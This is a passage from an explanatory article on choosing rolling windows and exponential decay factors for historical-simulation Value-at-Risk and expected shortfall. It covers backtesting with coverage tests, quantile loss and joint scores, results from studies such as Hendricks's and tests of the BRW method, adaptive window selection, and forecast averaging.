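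Exponential decay may not be the right shape for volatility. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (Hassler and Pohle, 2019) studied two kinds of series, inflation and measured volatility, in which the influence of the past fades more slowly than exponentially. Models built for this long memory gave better forecasts than exponential smoothing. They did best when estimated on a medium-sized rolling window instead of the full record, which suggests that slow structural change also occurred.

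### An order for making the choice

A forecaster who wants a distribution can settle the matter in four steps, starting with the constraint that is known most firmly.

1. **Tail probability.** This sets a minimum amount of data. The newest day should have less weight than the tail probability, or one loss can fill the whole tail. Under decay, the half-life must then be longer than about 14 days for a 5% quantile and 69 days for a 1% quantile. Multiplying the effective number of observations by the tail probability shows how many losses the tail really rests on. (Legal minimums, which a later section covers, may require more.)
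2. **Forecast horizon.** For a longer horizon, lengthen the half-life. Araneda's results suggest a factor of about four between a week and a month for volatility, though nobody should expect the same factor for a tail quantile.
3. **Data frequency.** Weekly returns supply a fifth as many observations as daily ones, while the level drifts five times as much in variance between one observation and the next. The best half-life is then √5, or 2.2, times shorter when counted in observations but 2.2 times longer in calendar time. A half-life of 45 trading days for daily returns becomes about 20 weeks for weekly returns.
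4. **Expected kind of change.** For gradual drift, use decay and set its speed from a rough guess at the drift. For a large break with a known date, such as the end of a fixed exchange rate, start a window at the break as soon as it holds enough data. For turbulent spells that come and go, keep some weight on the last bad one.

The last step relies most on guesswork, but moderate errors there do little harm because accuracy barely changes near the optimum. Errors in the first step do more harm, because the forecast can then depend on a single day.

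### One choice for 5% and one for 1%

For a one-day forecast from daily returns, the best λ for variance would be about 0.97 if volatility drifts randomly, with no apparent breaks, and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 2%. The decay rates given earlier then imply λ = 0.985 for the 5% quantile and 0.988 for the 1% quantile.

At the 5% level, the forecaster can keep λ = 0.985. The half-life is 45 days, the newest day has about 1.5% of the weight, and the tail estimate is based on the equivalent of 6.4 losses. The best window would be 111 days.

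At the 1% level, the formula's answer fails the first step because the newest day has 1.2% of the weight, so a record loss would become the 1% VaR by itself. It also leaves an effective 1.6 losses in the tail. Raising λ to 0.992 lengthens the half-life to 86 days, reduces the newest day's weight to 0.8%, and increases the effective number of observations to about 250, or 2.5 losses in the tail. This is still little data, but raising λ much further would make the forecast stale.

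The best half-lives for the two quantiles are therefore 45 and 86 days, but a single weighted distribution can have only one. The table shows how using a decay factor of 0.992 for both affects the error. It also covers a faster drift of 4.4% a day, at which the RiskMetrics decay factor of 0.94 would be best for variance. Errors are the typical errors in VaR, as a percentage of its true value. They include both noise and staleness, are calculated assuming normal returns, and are rough where the tail holds few losses.

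| Daily drift in volatility | Quantile | Best λ by formula | Losses in the tail | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 0.992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.985 | 6.4 | 16% | 18% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.988 | 1.6 | 18% | 19% |
| 4.4% | 5% | 0.967 | 2.9 | 24% | 36% |
| 4.4% | 1% | 0.973 | 0.7 | 27% | 36% |

With slow drift, the conflict hardly matters. A shared λ of 0.992 raises the error of the 5% VaR only from 16% to 18%, and the same distribution gives a usable 1% VaR. With fast drift, the same λ makes the 5% VaR badly out of date. No λ works well for the 1% VaR, because a λ low enough to keep up with the market leaves less than one effective loss in the tail. The forecaster then has to get information about the tail from somewhere other than the weights.

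A single half-life is also a compromise when a portfolio holds many assets. Johansson and colleagues note that forecasters usually give volatilities a shorter half-life than correlations, since 100 assets have 100 volatilities but 4,950 correlations to estimate. Historical simulation keeps each day's market moves together, so it has to use the same half-life for both.

A forecaster can use a separate λ for each quantile, but the quantiles then no longer come from one distribution, and the 1% VaR could even be smaller than the 5% VaR. Suppose the 5% forecast uses λ = 0.94 and the 1% forecast uses 0.995. A record loss today gets 6% of the weight in the 5% forecast and becomes the 5% VaR. It gets only 0.5% of the weight in the 1% forecast, so without interpolation the 1% VaR is a smaller loss.

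The 1% VaR from the slower-decaying scheme cannot be smaller than the 5% VaR from the faster one if the faster scheme gives the newest day at most five times the weight that the slower one does. The ratio of the faster scheme's weight to the slower scheme's is largest for the newest day, so any group of days with 5% of the weight in the faster scheme has at least 1% in the slower one. The losses at or beyond the 5% VaR are such a group, so the 1% VaR must be at least as large. With decay factors of 0.985 and 0.992, the ratio for the newest day is about two, well below the limit of five.

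## Testing the choice against outcomes

The formulas for the best window or half-life depend on how fast the market drifts, which nobody observes directly. A forecaster can instead work out what each setting would have forecast on each past day and compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison is harder for a 1% VaR than for a 5% VaR, because losses near a 1% VaR occur on only a few days a year.

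### Forecasting each past day from earlier data

A walk-forward test repeats the real forecasting task on past dates. To choose a decay factor, the forecaster would:

1. Pick a few candidates, such as λ = 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995.
2. Take a past day, build each candidate's weights from the returns up to that day, and record its VaR and ES for the next day.
3. Score each forecast against the next day's loss.
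4. Move forward one day and repeat until the end of the tuning period.
5. Choose the candidate with the best average score, and judge it on a later period.

The later period is needed because the winner among several candidates usually owes part of its lead to luck, so its score in the tuning period makes it look better than it is. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* handles this by dividing 5,400 days of data for each of six share indices into three equal parts. The first 1,800 days are used to fit the individual forecasting methods, the next 1,800 to fit rules for combining their forecasts, and the last 1,800 to compare the results. Within each part, the fitting is repeated every day using the latest 1,800 days.

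All candidates should also be tested on the same days. Hendricks set aside 1,250 days before his first forecast, enough for his longest window, even though his shortest used only 50. If the short-window forecasts had started earlier, they would have been tested under different market conditions.

### Counting exceedances

A coverage test checks whether exceedances occur as often as they should. If a VaR with tail probability p has x exceedances in T days, the usual test, due to Paul Kupiec, calculates

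LR = 2 × [x ln((x/T)/p) + (T − x) ln((1 − x/T)/(1 − p))].

LR is zero when the observed rate x/T equals p and grows as the gap between them widens. If the forecast is correct and the record is long, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a value above 3.84 is evidence against the forecast.

For a 1% VaR and 250 days, the test accepts any number of exceedances from one to six. If the true exceedance rate were 1.5%, a year would have seven or more exceedances only about 8% of the time. If exceedances occurred on exactly 1.5% of the days in a record, the record would need to cover about seven years for the excess to be statistically significant.

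The results of coverage tests also don't depend on when the exceedances occur. If a forecast is right every day, an exceedance yesterday doesn't make one today more or less likely. Peter Christoffersen's test compares the exceedance rate on days that follow an exceedance with the rate on other days. Boudoukh and colleagues code each day as 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, calculate the correlation of this series with itself one to five days earlier, and test whether all five correlations could be zero. Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli's dynamic quantile test also checks whether the exceedance rate varies with the level of the VaR forecast.

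These tests have little power at the 1% level. In the first section's example, the constant VaR of 3.29% is too high in calm spells and too low in turbulent ones, yet the correlation between one day's exceedance and the next day's is only about 0.04. Most turbulent days pass without an exceedance, so the changing odds are hard to detect from the record of exceedances.

Pritsker found even smaller correlations in his simulations, where losses exceeded the historical 1% VaRs on only about 1.5% of days despite the forecasts' large and persistent errors. For the pound, the BRW method with λ = 0.97 had correlations between exceedances of only about 0.015 at each lag from one to six days. His test multiplies the number of days by the sum of the squared correlations and compares the result with 12.6, the 5% critical value for six lags. The number of days needed is therefore

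12.6 / (6 × 0.015²) ≈ 9,300,

or about 37 years of daily data. This is an informal estimate, because it treats the measured correlations as if they contained no sampling noise. With noise, a test on 37 years of data would detect the problem roughly three times in four.

The same calculation gives 9 to 21 years for equal weights at the 1% level, where the correlations were 0.02 to 0.03. At the 5% level, where they were about 0.05, 3.4 years would be enough. A bank that tests its 1% VaR on one year of data and finds three exceedances with no clustering has therefore learned very little about whether its half-life is right.

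Tests of expected shortfall (ES) have even less data to use, since they depend mostly on the days with exceedances. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts* uses a test of whether the average loss on those days matches the average ES forecast. *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)* (2017) proposes regression-based tests instead.

### Quantile loss

Quantile loss scores every forecast, including those on days without an exceedance. For a VaR of v, a tail probability p and an actual loss L, it equals

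p × (v − L) if L is at most v, and (1 − p) × (L − v) if L is larger.

Lower scores are better. For a 1% VaR, a forecast one percentage point below the actual loss adds 99 times as much to the score as a forecast one point above it. The average score is lowest at the true quantile. Raising the forecast v slightly adds p per unit to the score on days without an exceedance and lowers it by 1 − p per unit on days with one, and these effects cancel on average when the probability of an exceedance is exactly p.

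Suppose two forecasters each give a constant 1% VaR, one of 2% and the other of 3%. Over 250 days, the portfolio loses 2.8%, 3.5% and 5% on three days, and its value doesn't change on the other 247.

| Day's loss | Number of days | Score per day, VaR = 2% | Score per day, VaR = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 247 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 2.8% | 1 | 0.792 | 0.002 |
| 3.5% | 1 | 1.485 | 0.495 |
| 5% | 1 | 2.970 | 1.980 |
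| Total | 250 | 10.19 | 9.89 |

The higher VaR scores slightly better. Without the 3.5% loss, the totals would be 8.72 and 9.42, and the lower VaR would score better. A single day can therefore reverse a year's ranking at the 1% level.

Quantile loss is much better than exceedance counts at exposing a forecast that fails to adjust to changes in market volatility. In the example with calm and turbulent spells, the constant VaR of 3.29% has an average quantile loss of 0.041, compared with 0.021 for the correct VaR in each spell. The constant forecast incurs a small penalty on every calm day for being too high, and large penalties in turbulence for being too low. Comparing the two would usually give a clear result within a year. In practice, the correct VaR is unknown, and forecasts made with two different decay factors differ far less than these two.

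A Diebold–Mariano test checks whether a difference in average score between two methods could be due to chance, by dividing the average daily difference by its standard error. *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)* uses this test to rank its models. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts* applies a related procedure that keeps every method it cannot rule out as the best. With 1,800 test days and quantile loss for a 2.5% VaR, the procedure kept the weakest method in the comparison in four of the six markets.

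Cipollini, Gallo and Palandri (2023), in *Modeling and evaluating conditional quantile dynamics in VaR forecasts*, question whether quantile loss reliably identifies the most accurate forecasts. They simulated ten million returns with known quantiles and found that BRW weights with λ = 0.95 had the lowest quantile loss of ten methods at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels. Yet the forecasts with λ = 0.95 were the furthest from the true quantiles. They advise caution when a form of historical simulation scores better on quantile loss.

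Their figures suggest a different explanation. If simulated returns are independent, then in a sample that large, no forecast based only on earlier returns can have a lower average quantile loss than the true quantile. At the 10% level, their best tracking method stayed within about 0.016 of the true quantile and had a loss of 0.162. An error of that size can change the loss by at most 0.014, so the true quantile's loss was at least 0.148. The BRW forecast's loss was 0.135, below that minimum.

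The same forecasts had almost no exceedances of the 1% VaR with either λ = 0.95 or λ = 0.99. This would happen if each forecast included the return used to score it. That return would have 5% or 1% of the weight, enough to make the 1% VaR at least as large as the day's loss. The most likely cause is a one-day error in the dates, which would make fast decay look best in any test.

### Scoring VaR and ES together

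No score has its lowest average at the true ES when it judges ES alone. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that scores for VaR and ES together do exist. With losses as positive numbers, and leaving out a constant, one of the scores in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts* is

ln e + [v + max(L − v, 0)/p] / e,

where v is the VaR forecast and e is the ES forecast.

The expression in square brackets has its lowest average, A, when v is the true VaR, and A equals the true ES. The average score is then ln e + A/e, which is smallest when e = A. The true VaR and true ES together therefore give the lowest average score.

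The score depends heavily on a few days. With p = 2.5%, a VaR of 2% and an ES of 2.5%, every day without an exceedance scores 1.7, while a day with a 4% loss scores 33.7.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges all the scenarios and their weights at once. For scenarios xᵢ with weights wᵢ and an actual return y, it equals

the sum of wᵢ|xᵢ − y| over all scenarios, minus half the sum of wᵢwⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i and j.

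The first part is the average distance between the scenarios and the outcome. On its own, it would favor putting all the weight on one central value, so the second part lowers the score when the scenarios are more spread out. Lower scores are again better.

In the five-return example from the first section, equal weights put less probability on large moves than recency weights did. If the next return is −1.5%, recency weights do better, with a CRPS of 0.64 compared with 0.86 for equal weights. If the next return is only +0.3%, equal weights do better, with a CRPS of 0.34 compared with 0.68.

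The CRPS equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all probabilities from 0 to 1. It suits a forecaster who needs the whole distribution, but it is a poor measure of accuracy in the tail. For a correct normal forecast, quantiles below the 5% level contribute only 1% of the average CRPS, and those below the 1% level contribute 0.05%. The middle of the distribution therefore mostly determines which half-life has the best CRPS. A risk manager who needs the 1% VaR should choose the half-life by the quantile loss at the 1% level instead.

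### Choosing λ by its score

The BRW method already minimises a form of quantile loss. Its forecast is the single number v with the lowest exponentially weighted quantile loss over past days. Raising v slightly reduces the quantile loss on days when the actual loss was above v and increases it on the rest, so the best v is the weighted quantile, which has exactly p of the weight above it. *Using Exponentially Weighted Quantile Regression to Estimate Value at Risk* (Taylor, 2008) extends this by letting the quantile depend on other variables while still giving old observations less weight.

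The forecaster can use the same loss to choose λ, provided they score each forecast on the following day's return. Scoring on the data used for the fit would always favour fast decay, because a quantile fitted to little more than yesterday's return has almost no loss on that return.

Maximum likelihood is another way to choose the decay factor. *Kernel density estimation for time series data* (Andrew Harvey and Vitaliy Oryshchenko, 2012) combines kernel smoothing with declining weights, so the forecast has a density at every possible return. The decay factor and the width of the kernels can then be set to maximise the sum of the log densities at the actual next-day returns. The smoothing is essential because an unsmoothed set of scenarios gives zero probability to any return that has not occurred before, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Like the CRPS, this criterion uses all returns,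 so it estimates λ more precisely than 1% quantile loss does, but the resulting half-life may suit the centre of the distribution better than the tail.

Quantile loss cannot distinguish between similar values of λ. In the previous section's example with slow drift, the typical error in the 1% VaR was 18% at the best decay factor, 0.988, and 19% at 0.992. If returns are normally distributed, this changes the average quantile loss by less than 1%. If the two VaRs typically differ by 5% on a given day, it would take around 40 years of data to tell which decay factor is better. The forecaster can safely try a handful of widely spaced values and prefer the slower decay when the scores are close, since it gives steadier forecasts.

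Choosing the method with the best past score can work poorly when the list of candidates is long. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts* tests a rule that uses whichever method had the lowest joint score over the latest 1,800 days. When the rule chose among 90 methods, it did worse on average than 19 ways of combining their forecasts. When it chose among only six methods and looked back 900 days, its scores were on average 17.1% better than those of a 250-day historical simulation, close to the 17.4% of the best combinations. Scenario weights are also easy to average, because the average of the weights for λ = 0.97 and λ = 0.99 is a valid set of weights.

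### Hendricks: different winners on different criteria

Of Hendricks's twelve methods, four use historical simulation with equal weights, five estimate a standard deviation from equally weighted returns over 50 to 1,250 days, and three estimate it with exponential decay. The last eight convert the standard deviation to VaR by assuming normal returns, so none of the twelve is the BRW method. He applied each method to the 1,000 currency portfolios on about 3,000 days and compared the methods on nine criteria. The table gives the 1% VaR results for five of the criteria.

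| Method | Outcomes within VaR | Increase needed for 99% | Correlation with size of next move | Yearly volatility of VaR | Average VaR after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, 125 days | 98.3% | 14% | 0.12 | 55% | +3% |
| Historical simulation, 250 days | 98.7% | 6% | 0.10 | 30% | +2% |
| Historical simulation, 500 days | 98.8% | 5% | 0.05 | 15% | +3% |
| Historical simulation, 1,250 days | 99.0% | 0% | 0.01 | 6% | +3% |
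| Normal, λ = 0.94 | 98.2% | 14% | 0.23 | 91% | −4% |
| Normal, λ = 0.97 | 98.4% | 12% | 0.22 | 47% | −4% |
| Normal, λ = 0.99 | 98.5% | 10% | 0.17 | 16% | −3% |

The last column shows each method's average VaR, relative to the average of the twelve methods, after Hendricks multiplied it by the factor that would have given exactly 99% coverage. A smaller figure means the bank would have needed less capital for the same protection.

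The longest window has the best coverage, but its risk estimates barely distinguish calm days from turbulent ones. Methods with fast decay track risk best, but their estimates must be raised by 10% or more to reach the intended coverage. Hendricks recommended no single method, and the remaining criteria, including the average and largest losses beyond VaR, do not identify a best one either.

Comparing the two groups that assume normal returns isolates the effect of the weights. The 50-day window is closest to λ = 0.97 in effective number of observations, and the 250-day window is closest to λ = 0.99. VaR's correlation with the size of the next move is 0.22 with decay and 0.19 with the window in the first pair, and 0.17 and 0.13 in the second. After scaling, the VaR with decay is about two percentage points smaller in both pairs. Exponential decay therefore has a small advantage over a window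 with a similar effective number of observations.

The scaling factors behind these results come from hindsight, so no bank could have applied them at the time. The 1,000 portfolios all hold the same eight currencies over the same twelve years, so they provide far less evidence than 1,000 separate tests would. Hendricks warns that the spread of results across them cannot serve as a standard error. The ranking also changed with the period. After scaling, the VaR from λ = 0.94 was among the smallest in 1983–1985, at 5% below average, but was 1% above average in 1986–1988.

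### Tests of the BRW method

Boudoukh and colleagues tested their method on four daily series from January 1991 to May 1997: the dollar–mark exchange rate, the price of Brent crude oil, the S&P 500, and an index of Brady bonds, which are restructured debts of developing countries. Every forecast used the latest 250 days, leaving 1,413 test days per series.

Besides the exceedance rate, they calculated a rolling error. They took the gap between the actual and expected number of exceedances in each stretch of 100 days, then averaged the gaps. The expected number is one for a 1% VaR and five for a 5% VaR. They noted that even a good forecast cannot have an error of zero, but did not calculate what error to expect from one. If exceedances are independent and occur at the right rate, the average gap is 0.73 at the 1% level and 1.71 at the 5% level.

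Mercadier and Lardy used the same measures in their test on data from 1997 to 2021.

| Data | Weights | 1% VaR: exceedances | 1% VaR: rolling error | 5% VaR: exceedances | 5% VaR: rolling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1997 | Equal | 1.26% | 1.16 | 5.21% | 2.57 |
| 1991–1997 | λ = 0.97 | 1.73% | 0.92 | 5.65% | 1.76 |
| 1991–1997 | λ = 0.99 | 1.32% | 0.90 | 5.30% | 2.21 |
| 1997–2021 | Equal | 1.54% | 1.31 | 5.53% | 3.22 |
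| 1997–2021 | λ = 0.98 | 1.33% | 0.85 | 5.13% | 1.89 |
| Correct forecast | – | 1.00% | 0.73 | 5.00% | 1.71 |

In the earlier data, equal weights give the most accurate exceedance rate and decay gives the lower rolling error. The exceedances under decay are too frequent at the 1% level but more evenly spread. (The text of the 1990s paper quotes 1.32 and 1.87 as the errors of the BRW method and a RiskMetrics-style forecast at λ = 0.99. Those are their exceedance rates, and the errors in its table are 0.90 and 1.45.)

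The reported averages overstate the advantage of decay in this test. Boudoukh and colleagues describe them as averages of the four series, but the figures match averages of five, the four plus an equally weighted portfolio of them. Equal weights did especially badly on that portfolio. On the four series alone, the rolling errors at the 1% level are 1.07 for equal weights, 0.97 for λ = 0.97 and 0.91 for λ = 0.99. The improvement from decay is then 10% to 16% instead of 21% to 22%.

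The four series should have had about 57 exceedances of the 1% VaR in total. Equal weights gave 68, λ = 0.99 gave 76 and λ = 0.97 gave 99. If days were independent, these counts would typically vary by seven or eight, so only the count for λ = 0.97 is far outside what chance could explain. Its rate of 1.73% is close to the 1.8% that the earlier calculation gave for λ = 0.97 in a market that never changes, so a shortage of data in the tail can account for nearly all of the excess.

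Decay did not remove clustering everywhere. For the Brady bond index, exceedances of the 5% VaR were significantly clustered under every method and decay factor.

The rolling error has a flaw that favours the BRW method. For the dollar–mark rate at the 5% level, λ = 0.97 had a rolling error of 1.08, well below the 1.71 that a correct forecast would average, though luck may explain part of the gap. A method that raises VaR sharply after each exceedance and then lets it drift down until the next one can space its exceedances more evenly than chance would. This even spacing lowers the rolling error but would not in itself lower quantile loss.

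Mercadier and Lardy also tested their own composite VaR. It uses decay with λ = 0.98 to estimate the scale of a normal distribution and of a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails. It then averages the two resulting VaRs, giving more weight to the distribution that fits better. Losses exceeded the composite 1% VaR on 1.06% of days, compared with 1.33% for the BRW method with the same decay factor. Taking the tail from a formula thus corrected most of the 1% coverage error without changing λ. The composite's rolling error was slightly higher, at 0.95 against 0.85, and losses exceeded its 5% VaR too rarely, on 4.5% of days. Mercadier and Lardy conclude that no method was clearly the best.

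### Studies in which the BRW method does badly

Gomes (2024), in *An Assessment of Historical Simulation Techniques for VaR*, a master's thesis, reaches a less favourable verdict. He forecast VaR for a portfolio of four share indices, the S&P 500, FTSE 100, Euro Stoxx 50 and CAC 40, before, during and after the COVID-19 crisis. The BRW method was the least reliable of three and often underestimated risk, which he attributes to its dependence on recent observations. Plain historical simulation performed consistently. (The most accurate method, by John Hull and Alan White, also rescales the past returns, and a later section covers it.)

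Cipollini and colleagues found no benefit from recency weights in market data either. They used daily returns on 25 portfolios of American shares from 2010 to 2020, fitting on five years and forecasting the next. On quantile loss, BRW weights with λ = 0.95 or 0.99 lost to a quantile held constant all year more often than they beat it. But the researchers had first divided each return by a forecast of that day's volatility, which removed most of the changes in risk before the weights were applied. Fast decay therefore had little left to track, but still added noise.

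These results are compatible with the favourable ones once the differences between the tests are taken into account:

- **Decay factor.** At the 1% level, λ = 0.97 produces too many exceedances even in a stable market. A study that uses fast decay and counts exceedances will find the BRW method weak.
- **Tail probability.** In the 1991–1997 data, λ = 0.97 had a clearly lower rolling error than λ = 0.99 at the 5% level, but no advantage at the 1% level. The 5% tail contains enough losses to support the faster decay.
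- **Period.** The data for 1997–2021 include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, when an equally weighted year of calm returns was a poor guide. Equal weights had the better exceedance rate in 1991–1997 and the worse one in 1997–2021. Splitting the data around a single crisis, as Gomes does, leaves few exceedances in each part.
- **Score.** Exceedance counts reward a long memory. Measures of clustering reward a quick response to losses, which is what the BRW method does best.

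Both tests in the table compare exponential decay with an equally weighted window of about a year, which has 1.5 to 4 times as many effective observations. Neither includes a shorter window matched to the decay factor, so the tests cannot separate the benefit of declining weights from the benefit of using newer data. Hendricks's results come closest to separating the two, and they show a small benefit from the weights alone.

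### A test on weather forecasts

Weather services face the same choice when they correct the systematic errors of their computer models. They commonly fit the correction to a window of recent forecasts and the temperatures that followed, and move the window forward each day. *Remember the past*, a 2020 paper by Moritz Lang and colleagues, compared this rolling window with three alternatives for temperature forecasts across central Europe. One still used only the most recent days but restrained the fitting to keep the correction more stable. The other two also used data from earlier years.

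The two schemes with several years of data gave steadier corrections and better forecasts at all three types of weather station: in plains, near mountains and among mountains. They were usually better even after the forecasting model changed and the older data came from a previous version, because reducing noise mattered more than removing stale data. Older data are more useful here than for share returns because weather is seasonal, so forecast errors from last January are relevant to this January.

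## Letting the window or decay rate adapt

Some methods update the window length or half-life every day, while others correct the forecast after each outcome. Each still has a setting that controls how fast it reacts.

### The longest window that passes every test

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, lengthen the window until the older data do visible harm, a rule they summarise as "expansion until proven guilty". For a VaR forecast, write v_k for the VaR from the latest k days, and S_i(v) for the average quantile loss of a forecast v over the latest i days. A window of k days passes if

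S_i(v_k) − S_i(v_i) ≤ τ_i for every shorter window i,

where τ_i is a threshold. The left side is the excess loss. It is never negative, because v_i is the value with the lowest quantile loss on those i days. A large excess loss means that the older data have pulled the VaR away from the level that fits recent days. The method uses the longest window that passes.

The threshold has to allow for noise, because a short window's own VaR fits the random variation in those few days, which makes v_k look somewhat worse there even if nothing has changed. Huang and Wang use a threshold that shrinks as i grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√i for quantile loss and 1/i for squared error, multiplied by a constant the user chooses. They prove that with independent observations, the method's total excess loss is within logarithmic factors of the best that any method could guarantee. The forecaster doesn't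 need to know how often or how much the distribution changes.

They also tried the method on nurse staffing, using data on visits to New York City emergency departments. Planning with data from more than six months back cost twice as much as planning with only the previous week's data. The adaptive method cut costs by 3% to 64%, depending on the alternative it was compared with.

A faster version tries only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, and permanently discards all data from before a detected change. This suits a true break better than recurring turbulence, because once a calm period has shortened the window, the forecast can no longer use the losses from the last crisis.

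The method also does not fix the BRW method's failure to respond to gains. The test for a loss VaR treats a huge gain as just another day without an exceedance, so the gain provides no evidence for shortening the window.

### A threshold from resampled data

The constant in the threshold is hard to set because quantile loss has the same units as the returns. A constant that works for returns in percent is far too large for the same returns written as fractions. Li and colleagues replace the formula with a threshold calculated from the data. For each shorter window of i days, they:

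1. Draw i losses at random, with replacement, from the latest i days.
2. Calculate the VaR of the resampled losses.
3. Repeat this 500 or 1,000 times.
4. Score each of these VaRs on the actual latest i days, subtract the score of v_i, and take the 90th percentile of the differences as τ_i.

The threshold is therefore the excess loss that sampling noise alone would exceed about one time in ten. Li and colleagues prove that in large samples from an unchanging distribution, a much longer window fails any given comparison 10% of the time. But a long window must pass many overlapping comparisons, so the overall false alarm rate is higher. Li and colleagues have no formula for that rate.

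The choice of percentile matters little within limits. In a simulation with one jump in the mean, the mean squared error of the 5% VaR was almost the same at the 80th, 85th and 90th percentiles, but 44% higher at the 99th than at the 90th. The average window rose from 442 days at the 80th percentile to 732 at the 99th, compared with about 583 days for a window that always started at the break.

Drawing single days at random breaks up turbulent spells and makes the VaR look more precise than it is. For dependent data, Li and colleagues therefore use a moving block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive days and joins them. The run length is the cube root of the window length in days, rounded up, so a 250-day window uses seven-day runs. These are short compared with the 47-day half-life in Pritsker's volatility model for the pound, so the threshold is probably still too low. The method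 will sometimes mistake a passing turbulent spell for a break, though this may do little harm to tomorrow's VaR.

### Windows of 250 and 500 days

Li and colleagues illustrate the test with a distribution that changes after day 250. On day 501, the forecaster estimates the mean from either the latest 250 days or all 500. The 500-day mean lies halfway between the averages of the two halves. Under squared error, its excess loss on the latest 250 days is therefore a quarter of the squared difference between those averages. If the excess loss is above the threshold, the method uses only the latest 250 days.

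If the daily noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the threshold is about 2.71σ²/250, and the method drops the older half of the window when the averages of the two halves differ by more than 0.21σ. When the mean hasn't changed, this happens about 2% of the time. The rate is below 10% because the longer window shares half its data with the shorter one.

This caution makes the method miss moderate shifts. The 250-day mean is more accurate for any true shift above 0.09σ. With a shift of 0.2σ, the method would still keep all 500 days about half the time, although the 500-day mean's excess error is three times that of the 250-day mean.

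For VaR, the same calculation gives different results at the 5% and 1% levels. At the 5% level, the method would drop the older half about half the time if volatility had risen by 40% or fallen by 20%. At the 1% level, the tail contains too few losses for the method to detect a rise in volatility reliably, so it would usually keep the older half however large the rise. Even if prices had not moved at all in the first 250 days, the 500-day VaR would be only about 12% too low, and the threshold allows for a gap of about 17%.

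### Results in simulations and on the S&P 500

Li and colleagues simulate 2,000 days and forecast the 5% VaR for the last 1,500. The table shows the total quantile loss in excess of the true VaR's, averaged over 1,000 runs (lower is better).

| Simulated change | Bootstrap | Huang and Wang | 250 days | 500 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in the mean | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
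| Two jumps in the mean | 12.0 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 51.6 | 72.6 |
| Jumps in mean and variance | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 59.8 |
| Mean follows a sine wave | 5.0 | 52.8 | 10.2 | 27.6 | 57.8 |
| Mean follows a random walk | 5.4 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Mean follows a geometric random walk | 3.2 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.5 |

The bootstrap method is clearly best after abrupt jumps, but a fixed 250-day window does better under the two random drifts. Even 250 days was probably too long for those drifts. For the ordinary random walk, the formulas in the section on choosing the window give a best length of about 80 days for the 5% VaR, shorter than any fixed window in the test.

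Huang and Wang's method does badly in this table partly because of its constant. In forecasts of the mean, where the constant suited the data better, the method beat the bootstrap version after one jump (a total squared error of 14.8 against 17.9) and after two (22.6 against 41.7). When the noise variance changed too, its total squared error was 298, against 64 for the bootstrap version.

A further simulation, in which volatility rises halfway through, shows how much the units matter. The returns are fractions, with a standard deviation of about 0.006 before the change and 0.032 after it. With the constant that Li and colleagues used, the threshold for a 250-day comparison is about 0.09, but keeping the old VaR would add only about 0.005 in excess loss, so the method had almost no chance of rejecting anything. As expected from these numbers, they report that the method behaved much like using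 the full record.

The S&P 500 test compared average joint scores for daily VaR and ES forecasts from December 2006 to October 2025, with the bootstrap window capped at 1,000 days.

| Period | Bootstrap | Huang and Wang | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.264 | 2.315 | 2.357 | 2.412 | 2.417 | 2.445 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.251 | 3.185 | 3.663 | 3.832 | 4.041 | 4.178 |
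| COVID-19 | 4.050 | 3.875 | 4.175 | 4.106 | 4.222 | 4.141 |
| 2025 US tariffs | 2.312 | 2.386 | 2.389 | 2.404 | 2.302 | 2.329 |

Over the whole period, moving from a 250-day window to the bootstrap method improved the score by 0.092, slightly more than the gain from replacing the full record with a 250-day window. The ranking changed during the crises. Huang and Wang's method scored best in 2008 and during the pandemic, when its forecasts spiked sharply. Li and colleagues describe the spikes as an overreaction to passing shocks, but in those two crises they came with better scores. In the tariff episode a 750-day window scored best, but a margin of 0.010 over less than a year of data is weak evidence.

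The comparison includes no exponentially weighted method and no fixed window shorter than 250 days. A 250-day window corresponds to a decay factor of 0.992, which means much slower decay than the 0.97 or 0.98 used in many BRW tests. The results are good evidence that adapting the window beats fixing it at a year or more, but they don't show whether it beats ordinary exponential decay at a sensible rate.

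### Averaging over several windows

A forecaster who can't tell which window is best can average the forecasts from several. Quantile loss and squared error are convex, so the loss of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the separate losses. On any day, the loss from averaging is therefore no larger than the expected loss from picking one of the windows at random, though it can be larger than the loss from the best window.

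In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka (2025) tested this on next-day electricity prices in Germany, Spain and New England. They fitted the same regression to the latest 728 days, to each of six windows (56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days), and to each of the 673 windows from 56 to 728 days. The table gives the root mean squared error for two of the markets.

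| Market and method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 728 days | 28.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| Germany, average of 6 windows | 23.8 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Germany, average of 673 windows | 25.3 | 45.1 | 27.2 | 34.5 |
| New England, 728 days | 12.1 | 22.8 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| New England, average of 6 windows | 11.7 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| New England, average of 673 windows | 11.8 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 14.5 |

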